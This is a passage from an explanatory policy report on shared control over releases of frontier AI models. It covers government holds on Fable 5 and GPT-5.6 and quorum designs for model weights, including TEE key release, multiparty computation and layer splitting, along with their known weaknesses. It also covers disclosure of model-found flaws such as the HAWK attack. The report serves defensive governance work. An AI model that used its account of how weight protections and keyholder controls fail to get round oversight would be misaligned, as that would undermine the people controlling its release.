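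OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer systems.

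CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In early July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Legally, the official may have been right, since OpenAI had received no order. But the request came while Anthropic's models were under export controls, and a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight is not entirely free to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure.

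### What the delays cost

The public could use Fable 5 for just over three days, then lost access for between 18 and 19 days. Organisations cleared to use Mythos 5 waited 14 days for permission. GPT-5.6 reached the public about 13 days after its limited preview began, though some of that delay might have happened anyway. Counting the month of earlier meetings, the government's involvement with GPT-5.6 lasted about six weeks.

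Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers lost access to the new models but not the whole service. Security teams probably lost more, because they wanted the new models to find flaws before attackers did. Part of that loss continued after 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected defensive work with Fable 5 to become harder.

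The benefit is harder to estimate. If other models could do what Amazon's researchers made Fable 5 do, the shutdown denied attackers very little. It might still have been a reasonable precaution for a few days, while officials checked whether the same technique could produce something worse.

Commerce could stop the public from using Fable 5 only because the weights were on machines that Anthropic controlled. The model was offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Commerce could not have recalled the copies. The order also had no effect on Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and one of the models that reproduced the demonstration. A government therefore has to decide whether to allow the publication of weights before it happens, but it can let a hosted model launch and have it withdrawn if new evidence appears.

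### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Export law applies more clearly to model weights than to a chatbot. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Weights are technology that someone can hand over, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. It cites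 a 2016 Commerce rule under which potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

Commerce could reply that a rival can extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training its own model on Fable 5's answers. The essay answers by analogy with ordinary software, where the rule on deemed exports exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it.

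The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a small group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to nearly every foreigner. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at Commerce, wrote that it was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing controls had not traditionally covered it. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

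This uncertainty did not help Anthropic on 12 June, because a lawsuit takes weeks at least and ignoring the letter would have risked penalties if a court later upheld it. So a government can have a veto in practice for as long as a company is unwilling to test the law.

### A veto without a quorum

Compared with the other arrangements for sharing control of a release, the government's role had few defined rules:

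| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the release | The Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with Commerce also involved |
| Legal basis | Export controls | A request, with no order |
| Criteria | None published | None published |
| Record | A private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later | Company statements and press reports |
| Way to appeal | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Negotiation |

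In effect, each launch needed the agreement of both the company and the government, which is a 2-of-2 quorum. But nobody had settled who could agree on the government's behalf. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, a source told Axios. If that meant five offices, each with a 5% chance of being slow to respond or objecting by mistake, there would be a 23% chance that at least one would hold up a safe model. If approval from any three of the five were enough, the chance of a holdup would be 0.12%.

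Under the lower threshold, four offices could outvote the one that knows about a real danger. The NSA, for instance, may have secret information about what a foreign intelligence service plans to do with a model. That is a good reason to let a single agency stop a release, but a weaker reason to let it do so indefinitely. One agency could be allowed to suspend a model for three days, with the suspension ending then unless three of the five offices had seen the evidence and voted to extend it. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have returned on 15 June unless Commerce had persuaded two other offices. Such a limit matters more after a launch than before it, because customers may by then depend on the model.

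Adding more offices would not help if they all relied on the same testers, as Bybit's signers all relied on one web page. Kessler said that CAISI was responsible for assessing models, and CAISI also tested GPT-5.6.

Signed approvals would have helped here, as they would have at the joint Microsoft–OpenAI board. Anthropic's source said that the government did not object to Fable 5, but silence can mean that officials approved of the model, had not finished testing it, or had not read the message.

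### Arguments over government control

The main argument for a government veto is that a company's own keyholders share its interest in releasing models, while much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on people who never chose to use them. Government officials don't depend on the company's sales, and some have access to secret intelligence. The June events also suggest that asking a company to withdraw a model is not always enough, since Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 when asked.

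Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar case in an essay days before the letter. He compared advanced models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed mandatory technical testing like the US aviation regulator's. According to Rozenshtein, the essay supported letting the government block dangerous models but called for protection against political favouritism.

One of the main worries about how officials used the power is favouritism. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. Still, officials made a request to OpenAI, which had a limited launch, whereas they gave Anthropic an order that led to a complete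 shutdown. Officials published no criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflects politics or just the fact that Anthropic had already launched its model and declined to withdraw it.

Jonathan Iwry, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that users in allied countries lost Fable 5 overnight. It contrasts the secret American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when regulators may demand information about a model or test it.

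These objections are more about the lack of rules than the veto itself. A law could name the officials who may stop a release, state the test they must apply, require written reasons, and give the company a quick hearing. Some details of the tests would have to stay secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. But the agency could show those details to a judge or an outside panel with security clearance.

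### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies that build the most advanced models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait of this kind internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

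The plan would let the government act earlier than it did in June. Blocking training prevents the weights from being produced, whereas blocking a release leaves finished weights on the company's machines, where someone can steal them. The wait would give evaluators time to find a problem while the government still had the power to act on it. But a company that produced two much stronger models a year would spend four to six months of that year unable to use its newest model to build a successor, though its staff could continue with older models.

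Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Noah (2026) had argued in September, in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

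The charge has some merit. Outside testing and resident evaluators cost a large company a small part of its revenue but could keep a new competitor out of the market. Companies that help write a threshold can set it where their own models pass. Yet private negotiation also favours large companies, because they can send executives to meet the Commerce secretary, as Anthropic did in June. Published rules at least let competitors and critics see whom a threshold favours. Congress could reduce the danger by having people with no financial stake in the companies set the thresholds and by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier.

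### Rules adopted since

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Developers may have received a copy privately, but customers and foreign governments cannot see how officials will decide.

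At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as self-regulation based on internal controls and independent audits. The commitment does not create a legal process for stopping a release or appealing a decision to stop one.

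By early December 2026 Congress had not created such a process either. Democrats will control both houses from January, and members of the new Congress have shown interest in stricter rules. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes a two-thirds majority in each house to override.

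## Designs that split a model or its decryption key between organisations

The US government had no key to Fable 5, and OpenAI had only a promise that Microsoft would wait for the joint board. Several designs would give outside organisations some technical control, so that a model could not run without them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance. The three main routes are to have each party hold part of the model, compute on an unreadable share of it, or hold a share of the key that decrypts it.

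### Holding different layers

A neural network works in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving different layers to different parties. For example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs her layer and sends the results to Bob. He completes the calculation, measures the error, and sends back what Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither sees the other's weights, and either can stop the model by not responding.

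The protection depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing part. Martic and colleagues measured this by dividing the amount of retraining needed to reach a given performance by the amount of original training needed to reach it. A value of 1 would mean that stealing the other layers saved the thief no training. The researchers trained image classifiers and game-playing programs, replaced one part of each with random numbers, and retrained it with all the original data.

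Both image classifiers needed about 40% as much training as the original to recover fully, and much less to recover partially. Game-playing programs were harder to restore, because a damaged program plays badly and so generates poor examples to learn from. Giving one of these programs a store of its earlier games made restoring it much easier. The number of missing weights hardly affected the difficulty, so a small watchdog organisation could have real leverage by holding one small layer.

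For a model that cost $500 million to train, 40% is $200 million, which would stop most criminals but not a government. The 40% figure is an upper limit because Martic and colleagues tried only four ways of retraining, and it may not apply to today's language models.

Bob can also learn about Alice's layer from ordinary use. He sees its outputs, and if he also knows the inputs, he can train a substitute on those pairs. If her layer only multiplied its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, 4,096 independent pairs would be enough to calculate the whole table. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, report severe attacks on related schemes. One recovered weights that had been shuffled to hide them, and another reconstructed users' inputs from the numbers passed between the parts.

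### Computing without assembling the weights

Secure multiparty computation gives every party a random-looking share of each weight. Suppose a weight is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11. One server holds 3 and the other holds 4. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, they compute 6 and 8 separately, without either server having access to the 7. The results add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 2.

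Other steps are harder. For example, a network may need to replace negative numbers with zero, but a server can't tell from its share whether the full number is negative. The servers have to exchange messages to find out without revealing the number, and a language model needs an enormous number of such steps.

*FuseFSS* (2026) reports timings for a two-server system. With one graphics processor per server, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens once, which is the work needed to produce one new token. The servers also needed 160 gigabytes of single-use key material, prepared in advance. The security guarantee holds only if both servers follow the protocol and do not share what they know with each other.

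Larger models would be much slower. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that the largest conventional test has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They projected the time per token from published results:

| Method | 7 to 13 billion parameters, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers with keys prepared in advance (preparation excluded) | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
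| Three servers with secret shares | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, partly using encrypted arithmetic | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

Without this protection, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. At 115 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take 16 hours. The fastest method would also need about 1.4 terabytes of new key material for every token. Moving that much data would take about 20 minutes per token on a fast local network, or roughly a week for the whole answer.

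Adding more organisations slows inference further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time to run even small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay.

A fast system may also leave the weights unprotected. Many of these systems are designed to hide a customer's question from the company running the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), for example, encrypts the question but leaves the weights readable on the server. This protects the customer's privacy but gives nobody else control over the model.

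An advantage of splitting layers or computing on shares, rather than locking a file, is that every use needs the other parties' continued cooperation. But if one company trained the model alone and divided it afterwards, the others can't be sure that it erased the original.

### Releasing a key to a program that can identify itself

The third route encrypts the weights so that they can be read only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that hides a program's data from the machine's owner. A TEE is much smaller than the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, which are guarded parts of a data centre.

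A process called remote attestation shows the keyholders which program is running in the TEE. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in the TEE. The chip then signs a report containing the program's fingerprint and the public key, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each keyholder compares the fingerprint with the approved one, encrypts their share with the public key and sends it. Once enough shares arrive, the TEE can rebuild the decryption key.

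Turnkey's *QuorumOS* is a working system of this kind, although the company uses it to protect signing keys and other secrets rather than AI models. In *QuorumOS is now open source*, Turnkey reports more than two years of production use. The system separates two jobs that an AI developer might otherwise combine: one group approves the program and its settings, and another holds the key shares. In an example from Turnkey's *Manifest sets and share sets*, two of three engineers must approve the program before two of three security staff supply their shares.

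A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't reveal what it does. Turnkey's *Quorum deployments* describes how the company's keyholders build the program from source code themselves and check that the fingerprints match. Keyholders for an AI model would need to do the same or rely on someone who had.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar arrangement for AI models. The weights stay encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation, and then a single key-release service, rather than a quorum, sends the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised administrator of that service among the threats the design does not stop. Replacing the service with a group of keyholders, as Turnkey does, would address that weakness.

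The slowdown is small. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) cites a system that lost less than 20% of its throughput on models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found a negligible delay with larger models on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Checking the weights takes longer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), computing the fingerprint of a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would need about two hours, though several machines could share the work.

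### Chips with rules that several parties control

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that enforces a set of rules, such as limits on training very large models. Changing the rules would require signatures from several approvers, probably major states or groups of states.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approver must sign each change. This stops a majority from writing rules against one country, but it lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. They also consider requiring only k of n votes. With seven votes and a threshold of five, a country would need three votes to block a change alone, so major states would probably bargain for that many.

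Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, to make everyone install the latest version, and chips without a valid set would lock. A single approver could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next set. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension took two of three blocs, any two could demand concessions from the third by threatening to refuse.

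Nobody has built chips with this full set of features. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and AI chips are hard to seal because they need heavy cooling and fast connections to other chips.

| Design | Who could read the complete weights | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Different layers for each party | Anyone who obtains or rebuilds the missing layers | Experiments on small models in 2018 |
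| Multiparty computation | Enough parties pooling their shares | Prototypes up to 13 billion parameters |
| Key release to a TEE | The approved program, or an attacker who defeats the chip's protection | Turnkey runs a quorum version for other secrets; NVIDIA documents a version for AI models without one |
| Chips with jointly controlled rules | Whoever already has them, since the chips restrict use rather than hide weights | Proposal |

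### A release design with seven keyholders

Of these designs, key release to a TEE is the only one that is both fast enough for a large model and close to existing products. Suppose a developer wants a cloud company to run an unreleased model that will look for flaws in hospital software, and seven keyholders control the decryption key. The four insiders are the head of security, the head of safety testing and two non-executive directors. The three outsiders are an audit firm, a public testing body and a university. Releasing the key requires approval from at least three insiders and two outsiders.

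1. **Encrypt the weights.** The developer encrypts the model with a random 32-byte key and records the fingerprint of the original file. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* already recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit.
2. **Wrap the key.** The developer encrypts that short key with the outsiders' public key, then encrypts the result with the insiders' public key, and erases the original. If the keyholders change later, nobody has to encrypt 2 terabytes again.
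3. **Deal the shares.** Each group generates its private key jointly, using a threshold scheme, so no dealer ever knows it.
4. **Approve a specific release.** The developer writes a statement giving the fingerprints of the model and the program, the recipient, the purpose, the number of machines and an expiry date. Keyholders sign the whole statement, so nobody can reuse their approval for another model or customer. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends a similar practice, in which a model's producer signs claims about it.
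5. **Wait.** The developer puts the statement in a public log, and seven days pass. The outsiders do not use their shares before then, so the company can't skip the wait without the help of two of them.
6. **Decrypt inside the TEE.** The keyholders check the attestation report. Each computes a partial decryption and encrypts it so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE removes both layers of encryption from the key, decrypts the weights and checks their fingerprint.
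7. **Record the result.** The log shows who took part, which machines received the key and when their permission ends.

The signatures can't enforce the stated purpose by themselves. The program could enforce part of it by accepting only software from an approved list of hospital suppliers. If the program answers any question from the cloud company, there is only a promise that it will be used for the stated purpose.

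The developer could have used a simple 5-of-7 quorum, which also requires five people, but the two designs differ when the company's four keyholders act together. These figures again assume that each keyholder has an independent 5% chance of failing, except that the last column assumes all four company keyholders cooperate in the misuse.

| Rule | Misuse | Lockout | Misuse if all four insiders cooperate |
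|---|---|---|---|
| Any five of seven | 0.0006% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Three of four insiders and two of three outsiders | 0.00035% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The divided quorum makes lockout about five times as likely, but it makes a corrupt company about twenty times less likely to succeed. That is a good tradeoff if a lockout only delays the release. The developer should keep a separately guarded backup in case a lockout lasts.

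### Dismissal, court orders and death

The company could dismiss a safety chief who refused to sign and appoint someone more willing. It could eventually replace all four insiders this way, so protection against the company has to come from the three outsiders. They should serve fixed terms, with fees paid in advance, and removing one should require the other two to agree. Any change of keyholders should cancel pending approvals and restart the seven-day wait. The remaining keyholders should also renew their shares and erase the old ones, so that a former employee's share stops working.

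A court could order the insiders to decrypt the model, but they would need two outsiders to do it. If all seven keyholders are in one country, the same court could order enough of them to comply. Putting two outsiders in other countries would make that harder, although the developer would need advice on whether export law allows it. A court can stop a release more easily than force one, because two insiders or two outsiders can block it.

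*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a subpoena can't make a provider hand over questions it can't read. A single keyholder is in a similar position, since one share reveals nothing about the key. The argument fails for a group that holds enough shares. A court could also order the developer to write a different program to copy the weights out. That program would have a new fingerprint, so it would need new approvals, and the outsiders would at least know that something had changed.

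If one outsider dies or closes down, both of the others must take part until there is a replacement. That raises the group's chance of a lockout from 0.7% to about 10%. Giving the shares to institutions with named deputies reduces the risk from a death, but a firm can go bankrupt and a new government can abolish a public body. The two remaining outsiders can create a new share without rebuilding the key, as in the earlier election example. They should then decrypt a harmless test file with the new keyholder.

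### Why one person should be able to pause

This design requires five keyholders to release a model but only one to pause it, because a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken release. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly describes a design in which different kinds of change to a chip's rules can require approval from different parties.

Suppose seven keyholders each have an independent 30% chance of noticing that a planned release is dangerous. If any one of them can pause the release, the chance of a pause is 92%. If two must agree, it falls to 67%. But if each keyholder also has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe release by mistake, the one-person rule would delay 30% of safe releases and the two-person rule would delay 4%.

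A single keyholder could also abuse the power to pause a model. An employee in a pay dispute might threaten to pause it on launch day, an auditor might pause it to help a competitor, or a public body might delay a company that its government disliked. The developer can limit the damage by giving each keyholder one pause per release, of at most seven days, and requiring signed reasons in the log. Extending a pause would take three keyholders, including at least one insider and one outsider. Without an extension, a seven-week delay would take seven keyholders pausing in turn.

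A limit of one pause for the whole group would be worse, because an insider could use it up on a trivial objection before the outsiders finished reading the test results.

Pausing a running model requires another mechanism, because the TEE no longer needs the keyholders. The approved program could require a new signed permit every 24 hours and stop answering without one. A separate service would issue permits automatically unless someone had called a pause. The TEE would need a clock that the cloud company could not turn back. If the permit service failed, the model would stop for everyone.

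### Where the lock stops working

The design protects one encrypted file, but training produces many versions of a model. A developer that saves a copy every six hours for 90 days ends up with 360 copies, and the last few before the final one may be almost as capable. The developer can encrypt older copies to the same keyholders without their help, because encryption needs only their public keys. It has to keep the newest copies easier to open so that training can restart quickly after a hardware fault.

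Machines can hold the shares for those copies. Oxide, a computer manufacturer, splits the secret that unlocks a rack of servers among those servers, so they can restart without waiting for people. This protects the data if someone steals one server, but it doesn't give outside organisations any control over access. Researchers who need the weights every day also need working copies, so the developer has to rely on two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

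Weights inside a TEE are also less secure than encrypted weights in storage. According to Irregular, a security company that wrote a paper on confidential AI systems with Anthropic, the model runs there on unencrypted weights. The protection NVIDIA describes excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from indirect clues such as timing or power use. The cloud company houses the machines, so it is well placed to attempt both. A flaw in the approved program could also leak the weights, even if every keyholder acted honestly.

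After a quorum starts the first machine in Turnkey's system, that machine can pass the key to others running the same application without asking the keyholders again. This is convenient for a busy service, but an AI developer would have to write a limit on the number of copies into the approved program. If the file's decryption key leaked, changing the keyholders would not help, because the key would still decrypt every old copy. If the keyholders approve a public download, or send the weights to a recipient outside a TEE, splitting the key no longer protects the weights.

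Someone can also imitate a model without its weights, by training another model on its answers. Neither multiparty computation nor a TEE prevents this, since the user has to receive the answers. Limiting the number of questions makes imitation slower and more expensive. Hiding the questions from the company that runs the model could make imitation harder to notice, and *FuseFSS* acknowledges that private computation may complicate detecting abuse. The developer could include monitoring in the approved program that runs inside the TEE, but the keyholders would then have to judge whether that monitoring was good enough before releasing the key.

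## Who decides to publish dangerous results found by a model

A quorum that guards a model's weights does not control what the model finds once it is running. Anthropic faced this problem twice in 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model. In April the company began Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to look for software flaws. In July it published an attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

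### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method of signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a NIST competition to choose new standards, and nobody had deployed it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found and checked an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

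HAWK starts with a regular grid of points in many dimensions, called a lattice, and disguises it with a secret transformation. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the size of a forger's problem. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, a small version that exists only as a research target, this cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The two full-size versions remain impractical to attack, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that restoring their intended security would have made HAWK uncompetitive.

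Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), part of a company that sells security assessments, summarises the discussion that followed. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so they could decide quickly, and they withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement.

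Anthropic describes the release as coordinated, but does not say who chose the date or whether the designers, NIST or government officials could have postponed it. Advance notice lets people object but does not let them block a release, as a keyholder could. Based on the published account, Anthropic appears to have kept the final decision.

A much longer delay might have achieved little. Another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to produce a different, weaker attack on HAWK, described in a draft dated 17 July. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached results similar to Mythos Preview's later the same week, although the attack may already have been public by then. Several people were unusually likely to find the same weakness in HAWK, because the competition invited attacks and van Gent and Pulles had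 pointed to a promising route. A flaw in an obscure program might stay hidden for longer.

### Disclosure by deadline

Security researchers have long shared decisions about publishing software flaws through a practice called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor or, for open-source software, to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The vendor then prepares a fix. If the vendor does not reply, the finder can ask an outside coordinator to help reach the people responsible. The finder also sets a deadline and publishes the flaw once that deadline passes.

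A vendor can ask for more time but can't veto publication, so the information becomes public even if the vendor ignores the report. In a quorum, keyholders who ignore a request block the release.

Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, both announced stricter timetables in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*.

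| | Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | The same as for serious flaws |
| Full details after a fix | About 45 days later | About 30 days later | At the original deadline |
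| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days | Google's separate policy applies |

Both organisations shortened their deadlines because when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. They disagree about what should happen after a fix. Under Project Zero's former *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a fix on day 47, Project Zero waited until day 77 to publish the details, so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich argues that this pause no longer helps much, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. Anthropic still allows 30 days, which helps only against attackers who don't study the fix themselves.

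They also treat severity differently. Silvanovich points out that attackers are as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. But they can do more harm with a serious flaw, so a shorter deadline for fixing it makes sense when a vendor can't fix everything at once.

Some vulnerabilities take longer to fix than standard disclosure deadlines allow. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* permits a 14-day extension if a vendor is making progress, and longer ones for unusually complex repairs. Project Zero has also made rare exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

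### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A partner that found a flaw in its own product was both the finder and the vendor, so no outside finder was waiting to publish it.

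Confidentiality agreements at first limited what partners could share. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying the partners had asked for these agreements and that the company later loosened them. Regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Secrecy protected a partner while it repaired its systems but could leave another bank unaware that it had the same weakness.

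Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It hired six outside security firms to reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that these firms also notify the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings directly, sometimes because maintainers have asked for them unchecked. By 2 November, Anthropic had recorded these totals for all its Claude models:

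| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the firms' review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about a sixth of the possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the 5,087 sent to them. Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some of the direct reports may be false alarms. But in May it had already said that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

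This backlog makes a deadline harder to enforce. If every deadline passed at once, Anthropic would have to publish up to 4,458 reported flaws with no known fix. In June the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws had passed the limit, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Although publication was supposed to be the default, Anthropic still had to carry it out.

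Outsiders can track part of what Anthropic is withholding through a public ledger of 7,349 entries. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint that would expose any later change to the details. It adds the severity after notifying the maintainer, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. The ledger is weaker evidence of timing, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint first appeared. Outsiders also can't use the ledger to detect findings that Anthropic never entered.

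### When silence should mean publication

Publishing an unfixed flaw usually increases the immediate danger to people who use the software. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding it on their own, they have a 26% chance of finding it within 30 days. Publishing reveals it to all of them at once, so waiting is safer if a fix will be ready within the month.

The argument for a deadline is that the vendor might take much longer without one. A vendor that expects publication has a reason to hurry, but it will expect publication only if finders usually keep to their deadlines. The right length depends on how likely others are to find the same flaw. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, it reaches 60% within 90 days, but at 0.1% a day it reaches only 9%, which makes the traditional 90 days look more reasonable. Vendors warned Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if they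 could not meet a deadline, so Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages.

A publication deadline works best when somebody can repair the problem and needs pressure to do it. No vendor can issue a fix for a method of making a biological weapon, so publishing the method would help attackers without speeding up a repair. Refusing to publish is therefore the safer default, even if a few deserving researchers have to wait for access.

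An attack on a widely used cipher would be a harder case. Users would need to know the cipher was unsafe, but replacing it everywhere could take years, and the published method would work against anyone still using it. Anthropic says academia, government and industry need to help decide how to handle such a discovery, but it has not proposed a procedure.

Someone who finds an attack could prove that it exists without publishing it, by recovering the secret of a test key that someone else created. This would give organisations a reason to replace the cipher, but it would also tell rival researchers that the search was worthwhile. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. Even a short announcement can therefore give rivals valuable information.

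Project Zero accepted a smaller version of this risk in 2025, when it announced a trial of naming the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). A panel that controlled a dangerous result could use a similar rule. The method would stay secret until enough holders approved its release, but the panel would disclose that the problem exists after 30 days unless they agreed to keep it secret longer. If holders were absent, the public could then learn that a problem exists, but not how to exploit it.

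### How many outputs a quorum can review

If three keyholders each spend ten minutes reviewing an output, 1,000 outputs a day take 500 person-hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 63 people. A model that serves the public may produce far more than 1,000 outputs a day.

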